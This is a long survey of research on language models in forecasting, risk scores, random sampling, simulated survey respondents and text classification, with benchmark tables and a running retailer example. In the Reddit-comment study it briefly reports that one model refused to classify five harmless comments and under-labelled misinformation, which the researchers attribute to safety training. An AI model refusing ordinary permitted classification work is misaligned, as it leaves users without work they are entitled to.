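An ablation removes one component of a system to measure what it contributes. In *Are Language Models Actually Useful for Time Series Forecasting?*, Tan, Merrill and colleagues (2024) ran ablations on three forecasters, Time-LLM, OneFitsAll and CALF, the last two of which use GPT-2. They made three smaller versions of each forecaster. One connected the input layer directly to the output layer. The others replaced the language model with a single attention layer or a single transformer block, the unit that language models stack many times. They trained all the versions on 13 datasets, including electricity use, road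 traffic and flu cases, and used two error measures, which gave 26 comparisons per forecaster.

At least one smaller version beat Time-LLM in all 26 comparisons, beat CALF in 22 and beat OneFitsAll in 19. On the weather data, Time-LLM had 6,642 million parameters and took 3,003 minutes to train, while the smaller versions had 0.245 million parameters and took about two minutes on average.

These counts exaggerate the advantage of the smaller versions, because each original competes with three of them. If all four were equally good, the original would come first in about a quarter of the comparisons, or 6.5 out of 26. OneFitsAll came first in 7, which suggests that its language model neither helped nor hurt. Despite its 6.6 billion parameters, Time-LLM still does worse when compared only with the version that has nothing in place of the language model, losing 16 comparisons, winning 9 and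 tying one.

Tan and colleagues also replaced CALF's pretrained weights with random ones and trained the network from scratch. They compared four versions, with pretrained or random weights and with or without fine-tuning. The version trained from scratch had the lowest error in 8 of 16 comparisons, and the original method had the lowest in 3. Then they shuffled the order of the input values. On one electricity dataset, shuffling raised Time-LLM's error by 51.8% and the error of the version without a language model by 56.0%. If the language model had made Time-LLM better at using order, shuffling should have raised its error more than the other version's.

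Tan and colleagues tested existing methods on purely numerical series but still recommended using language models for forecasting where text matters.

### Replies to the ablation

Qiu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Role of LLMs in Time Series Forecasting*, argue that earlier tests used too little data. They trained GPT-2-based forecasters on 55 datasets together, then tested them on 10 of those datasets and 7 not used in training. The whole collection contained 8 billion observations. They compared versions with pretrained GPT-2, with the same network given random weights, and with no language model.

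With GPT-2's weights frozen, the pretrained version had the lowest error on 6 of the 10 familiar datasets and 6 of the 7 new ones. On the NASDAQ dataset, its squared error was 0.735, compared with 1.854 without a language model, but on road traffic, removing GPT-2 reduced the error from 0.401 to 0.377. Pretrained weights helped most when a series' behaviour changed over time. Replacing GPT-2 with the newer Qwen3 did not reliably improve the forecasts.

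Removing the language model still gave the best results on four of the ten familiar datasets, so Qiu and colleagues' claim that their findings "overturn prior negative assessments" is too strong for those datasets. The evidence for an advantage on new datasets is better, although it comes from only seven. *Chronicle* (2026) trains one model from scratch on both text and time series, which avoids the question of whether text training transfers.

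Some practitioners disagree that pretraining helps when conditions change. In Risk.net's *Why know-it-all LLMs make second-rate forecasters*, Alexander Denev of the inflation-forecasting firm Turnleaf Analytics argues that simple models adapt faster to shocks such as new tariffs. He says that ChatGPT and pretrained forecasting models from Google and Amazon had much larger errors than his firm's own models, but the article gives no figures.

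### Foundation models trained on time series

A time-series foundation model is the counterpart of TabPFN for forecasting. It is a single network, pretrained on series from many fields, that forecasts a new series from that series' past values without further training. Current examples include Google's TimesFM-3 and Salesforce's Moirai-2.

*GIFT-Eval-CTX* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) compared such models with two LLMs from mid-2026 on 10,000 forecasting problems from 20 public datasets. The forecasts covered 30 to 900 time steps. The table gives errors relative to the seasonal naive forecast, so a score below 1 is better than repeating last season. "Description" means the method also received a summary of what would happen.

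| Method | Input | Short horizon | Medium | Long | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM-3 | History | 0.750 | 0.795 | 0.823 | 0.780 |
| Moirai-2 | History | 0.740 | 0.798 | 0.852 | 0.782 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | History | 0.851 | 1.071 | 1.049 | 0.953 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | History | 0.967 | 1.325 | 1.206 | 1.109 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | History and description | 0.417 | 0.727 | 0.782 | 0.565 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | History and description | 0.538 | 1.077 | 1.147 | 0.781 |
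| MoiraiAgent | History and description | 0.398 | 0.623 | 0.603 | 0.497 |

Given only the history, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 both did worse than all four foundation models tested. Over medium and long horizons, they also did worse than the seasonal naive forecast. One reason is that they often wrote the wrong number of values. Over medium horizons, GPT-5.6 Sol gave the requested number in 38.9% of its replies and Claude Opus 4.8 in 2.3%. The researchers cut long replies and padded short ones.

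Liu and colleagues used only problems on which leading foundation models had done badly. This selection put the foundation models at a disadvantage, so it can't explain why the LLMs did worse than they did.

Contamination could favour foundation models in benchmark comparisons, because they train on public archives that also supply the benchmarks. *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) reports that the original TimesFM appears to have been pretrained and tested on the same hourly traffic dataset. *TSFMAudit* (2026) looks for such overlap by briefly fine-tuning a model on a dataset and observing how it adapts. According to *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?* (2026), only data recorded after a model's release are certain to be new to it, but newer data can be harder or easier to forecast for unrelated reasons.

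### When information about the future helps

Suppose the retailer's courier announces a strike for the second week of March. If the complaints series contains no earlier strike, an ARIMA model cannot estimate the effect. An LLM can read the announcement and raise the forecast for that week, using what its training text contains about strikes.

The lower rows of the table show how much accurate information about the future can help. Each description gave the trend, the highest and lowest future values, and the timing and size of unusual changes. These descriptions reduced GPT-5.6 Sol's error by 40.7% and Claude Opus 4.8's by 29.6%. MoiraiAgent, which uses GPT-5.6 Sol to edit a Moirai-2 forecast with code, did best and always returned the right number of values. Salesforce makes both Moirai-2 and MoiraiAgent, and its researchers ran the test.

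The retailer should expect smaller gains than these because Liu and colleagues derived the descriptions from the actual future values, whereas a strike notice gives a date but not the number of extra complaints. The foundation models did not receive the descriptions, so the last three rows don't compare methods with equal information. Information about lasting shifts in level reduced GPT-5.6 Sol's error by about two-thirds, but information about changes in seasonal patterns reduced it by only 6%.

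*WhatIf-Bench* (Ashok, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) gives all methods the same numerical information about the future. Its data come from simulators of data centres, power grids, road traffic and water networks, with known relationships added between each target series and one to five drivers. The methods receive past values of the target and the drivers, along with the drivers' future values, and the LLMs receive all of this as text. The score is the percentage reduction in error compared with repeating the last value.

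Claude Opus 4.8 scored 72.5% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 70%, while the best foundation models scored 61% to 65% and an untuned XGBoost scored 43%. So LLMs can use numerical drivers well when there are only a few, although Claude Opus 4.6 did badly on the wide tables described earlier. All methods struggled when drivers took values outside their past range, scoring between −7% and 50%, compared with 48% to 85% when past events repeated. The retailer can forecast the effect of a 10% price cut much more safely if it has tried one before.

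News text can also improve forecasts. *From Long News to Accurate Forecast* (2026) found that removing news from an LLM-based forecaster increased its error in every field tested.

### Look-ahead leakage

A backtest evaluates a forecasting method on past data by giving it only what was known at the time and comparing its forecasts with what happened next. Backtests of LLMs can be misleading even if the prompt contains no later information, because the model may have learned the outcome during training. This problem, called look-ahead leakage, resembles the contamination of public tables. However, it can occur even if the exact test data were not in the training text, since a later news story about the outcome is enough.

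*Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2025) gives the example of Kodak. On 28 July 2020 the company announced a government loan to make ingredients for Covid-19 drugs, and its shares rose by as much as 318% the next day. Gao, Jiang and Yan gave Llama 3.3 70B only the company's name, its stock symbol and the date of the rise, and asked whether the price had gone up or down. The model gave "up" a probability of about 0.9999. If an analyst gives the model the loan headline and asks for a forecast, a correct answer is no evidence of forecasting skill, because the model may be recalling the rise.

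They repeated this question for many companies and dates. The model often gave a definite answer for dates before its training data ended in December 2023, but almost never for later dates. Its forecasts from headlines also looked more accurate when its output indicated recall of the company's price movement that day, but this link disappeared in 2024.

Partial recall of an outcome is enough to distort a forecasting test. Suppose a model without leaked information would give an event a probability of 0.4, and the event happens. The squared error is (1 − 0.4)² = 0.36. If leaked information moves the forecast halfway to the outcome, to 0.7, the error falls to 0.09. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, show that moving a forecast halfway to the outcome always removes 75% of its squared error.

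### How tests avoid it

Telling the model to ignore later events does not work. According to *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026), LLMs cannot reliably identify when a fact became known. Removing company names and dates from the prompt helps only partly, because other details can identify the event. Web search is another source of leakage. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes a date-restricted search that returned an article on the Electoral College. The article was relevant to the query only because of the events of 6 January 2021.

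A common check for leakage compares a model's accuracy before and after its training cutoff. But accuracy can fall after the cutoff without any leakage, because the model has legitimate knowledge of the period just before that date. Zhang and Stadie tested five leading models only on questions whose outcomes came after their training cutoffs. Four of the models still did significantly better on the earlier of these questions, which would count as leakage under the usual check. Zhang and Stadie recommend looking for a sudden jump in error exactly at the cutoff, or comparing the model with a similar one that has an earlier cutoff.

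Researchers can also train models only on text up to a cutoff date. *DatedGPT* (Yan, Tang and colleagues, 2026) trained twelve models, each on text collected no later than a particular year from 2013 to 2024, and used them to rate whether 61,290 news headlines were good or bad for a company's shares. When each headline was rated by a model trained only on text from earlier years, a one-standard-deviation rise in the rating was associated with a next-day return 0.283 percentage points higher. When the 2024 model rated all the headlines, the figure was 0.330. The difference suggests that leakage inflated the result, but the models have only 1.3 billion parameters, so the size of the effect may differ in frontier models.

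Live tests are the cleanest because the outcome does not exist yet when the model makes its forecast. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four LLM agents with web search over six months, collecting hourly estimates of sixteen US economic indicators before their official release. On a score that gives more weight to indicators that move share prices, GPT-5 tied with the median forecast in Bloomberg's survey of economists. Three checks found no evidence that the agents had copied published forecasts. Accuracy varied widely between indicators. The agents could search for news until the release, so their success is little evidence that an LLM can forecast from a column of past numbers.

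## Probabilities, random samples and population figures from a language model

An LLM can also supply numbers when the prompt contains no data. The retailer might ask how likely a customer is to leave after a nine-day delay, tell the LLM to pick complaints at random, or have it answer a satisfaction survey for customers who never replied. LLMs often rank cases by risk fairly well, but their probabilities can be far from the observed frequencies, and correcting them requires labelled cases. They are poor at drawing random samples. The best LLMs estimate poll results about as accurately as a poll of a few dozen people.

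### Three ways to get a probability

Suppose the prompt asks, "Will this customer leave? A. Yes. B. No." For some models, an analyst can see the probabilities of "A" and "B" as the next token. If these are 0.01 and 0.03, with the rest spread over other tokens, the estimated probability of leaving is 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.03) = 25%. LLMs tend to favour options in certain positions, so researchers usually swap the order of the options and average the results.

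The analyst can instead ask the model for a percentage, or ask it the yes-or-no question many times and count the yes answers. If 25 of 100 replies are yes, the estimate is 25%, give or take about 9 points.

Reading a model's token probabilities and asking it for a percentage can give different results for the same customer. The token probability of "yes" is the chance that the model will reply "yes" when asked whether the customer will leave, not the chance that the customer will leave. If 30% of similar customers leave, "no" is the best single answer, and a model trained to give the best answer may put 99% of its probability on it. If the prompt asks for a percentage, the best answer is 30%.

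When the model replies immediately, the frequencies of its repeated answers normally match the token probabilities, because the program draws each reply from those probabilities. But if the temperature, which controls how random the draw is, is set to zero, the program always takes the most probable token and every reply is the same. Frequencies and probabilities can also differ when the model writes out its reasoning first, because that reasoning can make one answer almost certain in each attempt, even though different attempts may reach different conclusions.

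*TRIAGE* (2026), a system that predicts deaths in hospital, uses token probabilities as risk scores, partly because they are finer-grained than numbers written in the model's answer. But Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that users usually see only the text, so stated confidence matters more to them.

### Calibration and the Brier score

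A set of probabilities is calibrated if events with a stated probability of 0.7 happen 70% of the time, and the same holds for every other value. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and a constant forecast of 0.5 always scores 0.25.

Suppose an LLM gives each of 100 customers a 0.9 probability of leaving, and 70 leave. The squared error is 0.1² = 0.01 for each of those 70 and 0.9² = 0.81 for each of the other 30. The Brier score is the mean of these errors, (70 × 0.01 + 30 × 0.81) / 100 = 0.25, the same as forecasting 0.5 for every customer. Forecasting 0.7 for every customer lowers the score to (70 × 0.09 + 30 × 0.49) / 100 = 0.21.

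The retailer can make this correction only if it knows that 70 of the 100 left. The correction is therefore supervised, even if the prompt contained no labelled examples. Platt scaling, a common form of this correction, fits a logistic regression with the LLM's score as its only input. The retailer then has to test the corrected probabilities on labelled cases it did not use to fit the correction.

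Researchers also report the expected calibration error. They sort the forecasts into bins, often ten, and average the gap between the mean forecast and the observed frequency, weighting each bin by its number of cases. In the example, the error is 0.2 before the correction and 0 after. A low calibration error is not enough to make forecasts useful, because giving every customer the overall leaving rate also produces an error of 0. The Brier score also improves when forecasts separate customers who are likely to leave from those who are not. A better model that gave 0.9 to 50 customers, of whom 45 left, and 0.5 to the other 50, of whom 25 left, would have a Brier score of 0.17.

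The ranking measure from the earlier comparisons, where 0.5 is chance, ignores calibration entirely. Halving every probability would leave it unchanged.

### Risk scores from census data

In *Evaluating language models as risk scores*, Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024) tested 17 LLMs on US census records with their software package, folktexts. In the main task, a model received ten facts about a person, such as age and education, and predicted whether the person earned more than $50,000 a year. The LLMs had no labelled examples, while logistic regression and XGBoost learned from 1.5 million.

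| Model | Calibration error, token probabilities | Calibration error, stated probabilities | Ranking, token probabilities | Ranking, stated probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3 70B before chat training | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3 70B after chat training | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Mixtral 8x22B before chat training | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
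| Mixtral 8x22B after chat training | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Logistic regression | 0.03 | | 0.79 | |
| XGBoost | 0.00 | | 0.90 | |

Most of the LLMs were better than logistic regression at ranking people by how likely they were to earn more than $50,000, but their token probabilities were badly calibrated. GPT-4o mini's probabilities had a Brier score of 0.24. About 37% of the people in the test earned more than $50,000, so giving everyone a probability of 0.37 would have scored slightly better, at 0.23.

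Chat training turned models from underconfident to overconfident. Token probabilities clustered around 0.5 before it and were often close to 0 or 1 afterwards. Llama 3 70B's average confidence went from 7 points below its accuracy to 22 points above it, with no gain in ranking. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense suggest that training encourages overconfidence partly because most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so guessing is always the better strategy. They found no calibration results in the published reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

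Asking for the probability as a number reduced the calibration error of most chat-trained models, but usually made their ranking slightly worse. At least one LLM was well calibrated on each of the five census tasks, but it was a different one each time, so an analyst would need some labelled data to choose. Good average calibration can also hide differences between groups. Mixtral 8x22B gave Black people scores 0.17 lower on average than Asian people with the same actual chance of a high income.

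### Newer tests, mostly on patients

The census results extend to other subjects. Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction*, used 31 tables on finance, medicine, transport and other fields to create 316 tasks of predicting one column from the rest. GPT-4o mini's median ranking score was 0.72, but it scored above 0.9 on some tasks and below chance on others. Its median calibration error was 0.24. On many tasks its probabilities were consistently too high or consistently too low, and a correction fitted to labelled cases can fix this.

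Only 19% of the variation in GPT-4o mini's ranking scores was between tables. The rest was between tasks on the same table, partly because some columns are easier to predict than others. Even so, an LLM that is good at predicting which customers will complain again may not be good at predicting which will leave. The LLM's own estimate of how well it would do was not a reliable guide either. Its probabilities were more useful, because extreme ones tended to be right more often, especially on tasks where the LLM did well. The retailer could therefore send cases with middling probabilities to an employee.

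Bigan and Dufour (2026), in *Performance of Large Language Models vs Conventional Machine Learning*, tested GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B on three sets of patient records published after the models' training data ended. With 10 or 20 labelled patients in the prompt, the LLMs mostly ranked patients better than trained models did, but their token probabilities clustered near 0 and 1 and their Brier scores were very poor. After Bigan and Dufour fitted a correction on the same few labelled patients, the scores became comparable to those of the best trained models. The corrected probabilities still varied considerably with the choice of patients. Bigan and Dufour did not apply a similar correction to the trained models, though it might have improved them too.

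Some 2026 models give better probabilities even without correction. In *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (2026), Claude, GPT-5.5 and Gemini forecast whether late-stage cancer trials would be completed. Their Brier scores were 0.101 to 0.130, compared with 0.193 for always giving the base rate. DeepSeek answered exactly 0% or 100% for 85% of the trials and scored 0.223, worse than the base rate, until Platt scaling lowered its score to 0.148. When the researchers repeated the questions, most forecasts moved by about 2 percentage points, but 21% of DeepSeek's jumped between 0% and 100%. The test used past events, so the models may have achieved some of the good scores by recalling outcomes.

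Fine-tuning on labelled outcomes can improve both calibration and ranking. In *Training Large Language Models to Predict Clinical Events* (2026), fine-tuning cut the Brier score of gpt-oss-120b from 0.199 to 0.145 and its calibration error from 0.127 to 0.040. GPT-5 reached almost the same scores, 0.146 and 0.042, without that training. *Large Language Models are Approximate Survival Estimators* (2026) found that frontier models gave realistic survival times for cancer patients but, for every cancer type tested, ranked patients less well than a random forest adapted to survival data.

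Estimating a probability is easier for an LLM when the prompt contains closely related frequencies. In *Scalable Delphi* (2026), LLMs estimated how often an AI agent would succeed at a set of cybersecurity tasks, given the success rates of the other agents. Their calibration errors were only 1.6 to 4.1 percentage points.

### Drawing a random sample

To estimate the share of complaints about late delivery, the retailer needs 400 complaints picked at random. An LLM that picks the complaint numbers itself is unlikely to give every complaint an equal chance of being chosen.

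*UnpredictaBench* (Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues, 2026) tests random sampling by language models on 448 problems. In some, the model must give one random value from a named distribution, such as a Poisson distribution with a mean of 18. Others describe a random process in words, show a short program that uses random numbers, or require a random shuffle of a short list. The researchers put each problem to a model 100 times in separate conversations and compared the answers with 10,000 draws from the true distribution.

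They used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares the share of the model's answers at or below each value with the same share of the true draws and finds the largest gap. If a model answers 18 every time in the Poisson problem, none of its answers are 17 or lower, while about 47% of true draws are. The largest gap is therefore at least 47 points, and the model fails. A model passes if the test's p-value is at least 0.0001, which with these sample sizes allows a gap of up to roughly 22 points. The main measure, KS@100, is the share of problems passed.

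| Model | Problems passed with 2 answers each | With 20 answers | With 100 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 Super 120B | 94.9% | 77.2% | 32.6% |
| GPT-4o | 97.1% | 74.2% | 23.9% |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 87.0% | 58.6% | 17.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.4% | 63.0% | 15.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97.8% | 33.8% | 4.7% |

With 100 answers per problem, every model passed fewer than 40% of the problems, although the test is lenient and an ordinary random number generator passes all of them. A user might not notice, because one or two answers nearly always look plausible (first column) and the lack of variety shows only over many. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed every shuffling problem, although the lists had only about three items on average.

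Raising the temperature to 1.2 improved Nemotron's average on the text and code problems to 39.6%. Among the four models that Abaskohi and colleagues tested, reasoning before answering added at most 3.5 points. Qwen3.5 35B's reasoning included many different values, but it kept giving the same final answer.

Abaskohi and colleagues write that chat training slightly raised the pass rate, but their figures for Qwen3.5 2B imply that the rate fell from 16.6% to 13.3% on the text and code problems.

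The benchmark does not cover models from the second half of 2026. The retailer can avoid the problem by drawing the 400 row numbers with one line of code.

### Knowledge of population figures

An LLM might know how common something is even if it cannot draw random samples that match that frequency. Plečko, Okanović and colleagues (2025), in *Epidemiology of Large Language Models*, tested this with 169 tasks based on ten US datasets on subjects including health, education, work and crime. One task was to estimate the share of people of each age who have ever used marijuana. Some tasks described people by up to five characteristics at once.

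The researchers asked each question in two ways. The first prompt was "Has a person aged 16 ever used marijuana?", and they read the token probabilities of yes and no. The second prompt asked for the probability and offered ranges such as 0% to 5%.

A score of 100 means the model's figures are statistically indistinguishable from the survey's, and 0 means they are no better than a crude guess. For a yes-or-no question, the guess is 50% for everyone, though in the tasks with several characteristics it is 0% or 100% if that comes closer. If the true share is 30%, the 50% guess is off by 20 points, so a model that answers 40% is off by half as much and scores about 50.

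| Way of asking | Best average score, one characteristic | Best average score, two to five characteristics |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities of the answers | 22 | 17 |
| Stated probability range | 41 | 33 |

Asking for the probability worked better, as it did for most chat-trained models on the census data. Results were best on arrests, census questions, degrees and occupations. Government websites publish the exact tables for three of these four, but a check found no link between memorisation and performance.

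Plečko and colleagues also scored a baseline that gives the true overall share for every group. It averaged 46 on the harder tasks, and they conclude that none of the models had captured much about how groups differ. This comparison is demanding, because someone who asks an LLM for the figure does not have the true overall share. The scoring is also harsh for rare events. If 5% of people have a condition and a model's estimate is 10%, the estimate scores 0, although it is useful for many purposes.

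The models date from 2025 or earlier. GPT-4.1 and o4-mini did better than the open models but still did poorly. Giving GPT-4.1 web search did not raise its score on any of 11 tasks where it had scored 0. Looking up a figure in a statistical office's published table is safer than asking an LLM to recall it.

### How many survey respondents an LLM replaces

The retailer could have an LLM answer its satisfaction survey for the 60% of complainants who never replied, although this would add no data from those customers. Argyle and colleagues introduced this technique, called "silicon sampling", in 2023. They gave GPT-3 the backgrounds of real survey respondents and had it answer as those people. According to the overview *AI-generated survey data*, GPT-3's vote choices correlated with the real ones at 0.90 to 0.94, but it failed for independents.

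In *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked 16 LLMs what percentage of a population would choose each answer to a survey question, and measured the accuracy of their estimates as a number of real respondents. An LLM is worth *r* respondents if its average squared error equals that of a random sample of *r* people. For a question that splits 60 to 40, a sample of 100 has a typical error of 4.9 percentage points, and a sample of 23 about 10.

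| Source of the estimate | Worth in respondents |
|---|---|
| **961 questions from older surveys** | |
| Equal shares for every answer | 4 |
| Real result for the same question in another population | 10 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, the best of the 16 LLMs | 23 |
| All 16 LLMs combined | 25 |
| **246 questions from weekly US polls, autumn 2026** | |
| Claude Fable 5.2 alone | 31 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and 12 other LLMs combined | 33 |
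| Claude Fable 5.2, given real results for half the survey | 51 |

If an LLM's estimate is as accurate as a survey of 23 people, combining it with a survey of 400 real respondents gives the accuracy of a survey of 423, provided the analyst weights the two correctly. This shortens the confidence interval by less than 3%. The gain is much larger when there are only 20 real respondents.

Using more LLMs hardly helps because they make the same mistakes. When the best model was wrong by more than five points, the second best was wrong in the same direction 93% of the time, so agreement between models is not evidence that they are right. Bang and colleagues also found signs of memorisation. Claude Fable 5.2 was as accurate as a sample of 345 respondents on the General Social Survey, a widely quoted US survey, but only as accurate as a sample of 13 to 79 on the six other programmes. It did worst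 on surveys from Africa and Latin America.

Real poll results can improve an LLM's estimates for subgroups. If an LLM overestimates support for a policy in the whole population, it probably overestimates it among Republicans too, so the difference it predicts between the two can be added to a real overall result. For example, if it predicts 58% overall and 66% among Republicans, and a poll finds 50% overall, the adjusted estimate for Republicans is 58%. Claude Fable 5.2's subgroup estimates were worth as much as polling 27 group members when unaided, and 163 when the prompt included the real overall result. But if pollsters had asked the same question within the past five weeks, their earlier result alone was worth 286 respondents, and pooling it with an LLM's unaided estimate added at most 1%.

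### Variation, subgroups and relations between answers

Bang and colleagues tested estimates of percentages. A simulated dataset, with one row of answers per invented person, can fail in other ways, such as getting the differences between groups wrong. Suppose 50% of younger and 60% of older customers are satisfied, but the simulation gives 20% and 90%. If the groups are equally large, the average is 55% in both cases, but the simulated difference is 70 points instead of 10. Simulating 10,000 customers would shrink the standard error of the average to about half a point, but the difference between the groups would still be wrong.

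Researchers have repeatedly found this kind of distortion. Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, had ChatGPT adopt personas and compared its answers with a US election survey. According to *AI-generated survey data*, 48% of the regression coefficients from the simulated answers were wrong, and some had the opposite sign. *Can Large Language Models Revolutionize Survey Research?* (2026) reports that, in one test, GPT-3.5 exaggerated hostility between political and racial groups about sevenfold.

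These were older models, but the problem persisted in 2026. The Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, tested "digital twins", simulated respondents meant to stand in for real people. The twins estimated public opinion poorly and made more errors for Republicans and Black adults (Smith, 2026, *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*). They also exaggerated differences between demographic groups and made some opinions look nearly universal, according to the companion report, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026).

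Digital twins can do well on questions that pollsters ask constantly. In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, Morris, Leff and Enns found that one system came within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of President Trump, but was up to 12.8 points off on newer or less prominent questions. Their report comes from Verasight, which sells surveys of real people.

An analyst who needs only a group's percentages should ask the LLM for them directly, because LLMs describe a group's distribution of answers better than they simulate its members, according to research reviewed in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026). The review also reports that simulated people often answer too consistently, which can distort relations between answers, such as whether dissatisfied customers are also more price-conscious. Neither detailed personas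 nor fine-tuning reproduced the correlations in the World Values Survey, an international survey of attitudes. In one comparison, a Gaussian copula, a standard statistical model of how variables move together, matched the best LLM respondents without using an LLM.

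## Classifying text by prompt or by trained classifier

To sort its 6,000 complaints by topic, the retailer can describe categories such as "late delivery" and "damaged goods" in a prompt and have an LLM assign them, or it can label some complaints by hand and train a classifier on those. Trained classifiers have outperformed prompted LLMs in most comparisons published in 2025 and 2026, particularly where coding rules give the categories meanings that their names don't convey. Prompted LLMs often do as well or better when the names make the meanings clear, and they cost far less for a few thousand texts.

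### How each pipeline works

For the prompted pipeline, the retailer writes a definition of each category, adds one complaint, and tells the LLM to reply with a category name. A short program repeats this for every complaint and matches each reply to the list of categories. Some replies may not match any category. Decision models avoid this problem because they can only choose from the list.

The trained pipeline usually starts from an encoder, a language model that turns a text into an embedding rather than writing replies. The best known are BERT and RoBERTa, which their developers pretrained by hiding words in a large body of text and having the network guess them. Encoders are small by current standards. For example, ModernBERT, released in 2024, has 149 million parameters.

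The analyst adds a final layer that gives each category a score *s*, then converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax formula, *p*ₖ = exp(*s*ₖ) / Σ exp(*s*ⱼ). If a complaint scores 2 for late delivery, 1 for damaged goods and 0 for anything else, the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The training penalty is −log *p* for the category the human coder chose, so it is 0.41 for late delivery and 1.41 for damaged goods. Fine-tuning goes through the labelled texts several times and adjusts the weights of the whole network to reduce the average penalty. The classifier can therefore learn unwritten habits of the coders, whereas an LLM prompted without examples has only the written definitions.

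### Terrorist attacks

The Global Terrorism Database records more than 200,000 attacks, and its coders assign each one to one or more of nine types. *Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?* (Meher, 2026) compared nine models on 2,000 attacks from 2017 or later. Three were trained on 170,623 earlier attacks. The other six received a prompt that listed the nine types, with no examples. An answer counted as accurate only if the model got all of an attack's types right.

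| Model | Method | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConfliBERT | Fine-tuned encoder, pretrained on texts about conflict | 79.7% | 0.71 |
| Confli-mBERT | Fine-tuned ModernBERT | 75.8% | 0.58 |
| ConflLlama | Fine-tuned LLM | 72.9% | 0.61 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Prompt | 65.9% | 0.60 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Prompt | 61.0% | 0.53 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Prompt | 56.5% | 0.49 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B, the best of three small open models | Prompt | 51.9% | 0.37 |

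Meher's conclusion that no prompted model matched any fine-tuned one holds for accuracy but not for macro-F1, the mean of the categories' F1 scores. Gemini 3 Flash had a slightly higher macro-F1 than the fine-tuned Confli-mBERT, which did badly on rare types of attack. A category's F1 is 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*), where *P* is the share of the model's uses of the label that are correct and *R* is the share of the true cases it finds. On the full set of later attacks, Confli-mBERT's F1 was 0.95 for bombings and 0.37 for hijackings, for which it had only 613 training examples.

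Gemini 3 Flash classified bombings as well as the trained models did, but its F1 for the type "Unknown" was 0.07. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.03 on that type, and ConfliBERT scored 0.65. The coders used "Unknown" for attacks that lacked the features of the other types, and a list of type names does not include that rule. About one attack in ten is "Unknown", so this type alone may account for about half of Gemini's 10-point deficit to Confli-mBERT. The result compares inexpensive LLMs given a bare prompt with models trained on a very large number of labels, so it is weaker evidence about careful prompts or the strongest LLMs.

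### Reddit comments

*Long Live Fine-Tuning* (Lee, Tian and colleagues, 2026) used far fewer labels. The researchers collected Reddit comments on three misleading claims, such as that one couple owns almost all of California's water. They sorted 900 of them into comments that spread the claim, comments that corrected it, and others, with 100 of each kind per claim. The trained models learned from four-fifths of the comments and classified the remaining fifth, and the researchers repeated this with a different fifth each time until every comment had been tested.

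RoBERTa reached a macro-F1 of 0.62 and DistilBERT, a smaller encoder, 0.59. The best prompted model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored 0.50, and the more capable Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.42. RoBERTa's lead was largest on the comments that spread a claim, where its F1 was 0.52, compared with 0.34 for Haiku and 0.17 for Sonnet.

Lee and colleagues attribute Sonnet's result to safety training, which may make it less likely to label a comment as spreading misinformation. It also refused to classify five of the 900 comments. The wording of the categories is another possible cause. For the water claim, the coding guide put expressions of outrage and hostility to billionaires in the same category as belief in the claim, but the prompt called that category "spreads misinformation", which doesn't obviously describe an angry remark about billionaires.

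Sonnet did much better when the prompt offered narrower labels for each claim, such as "outrage" and "endorse". It then scored 0.65, 0.52 and 0.54 on the three claims, while RoBERTa scored 0.69, 0.62 and 0.56. The researchers wrote these labels after looking at the annotated comments, so the improved prompt also depended on human labelling.

### Speeches, news and web pages

The main contrary evidence comes from *State of the Art in Text Classification for South Slavic Languages* (Kuzman Pungeršek, Rupnik and colleagues, 2025), which compared nine LLMs with existing fine-tuned classifiers on texts in English, Bosnian, Croatian, Macedonian, Serbian and Slovenian. The LLMs received brief label definitions and no examples.

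In labelling sentences from parliamentary speeches as positive, negative or neutral, most of the LLMs equalled or beat a classifier trained on 13,000 sentences. Only GPT-3.5 Turbo and a small DeepSeek model were consistently worse. But trained classifiers beat most of the LLMs at identifying the genre of a web page (8 labels), the topic of a news article (17 labels) and the policy topic of a speech (22 labels).

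Across all 14 test sets, the best LLMs had a better average rank than the trained classifiers (2.29 for GPT-5, 2.36 for GPT-4o and 3.21 for the trained classifiers, where 1 is best). The LLMs did best on the sentiment test set, but it was the only public one, so they may have seen it in training. The genre test sets in the South Slavic languages had only 80 texts each, and the researchers had removed difficult cases, which probably helped the trained classifier.

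### Everyday categories and codebook categories

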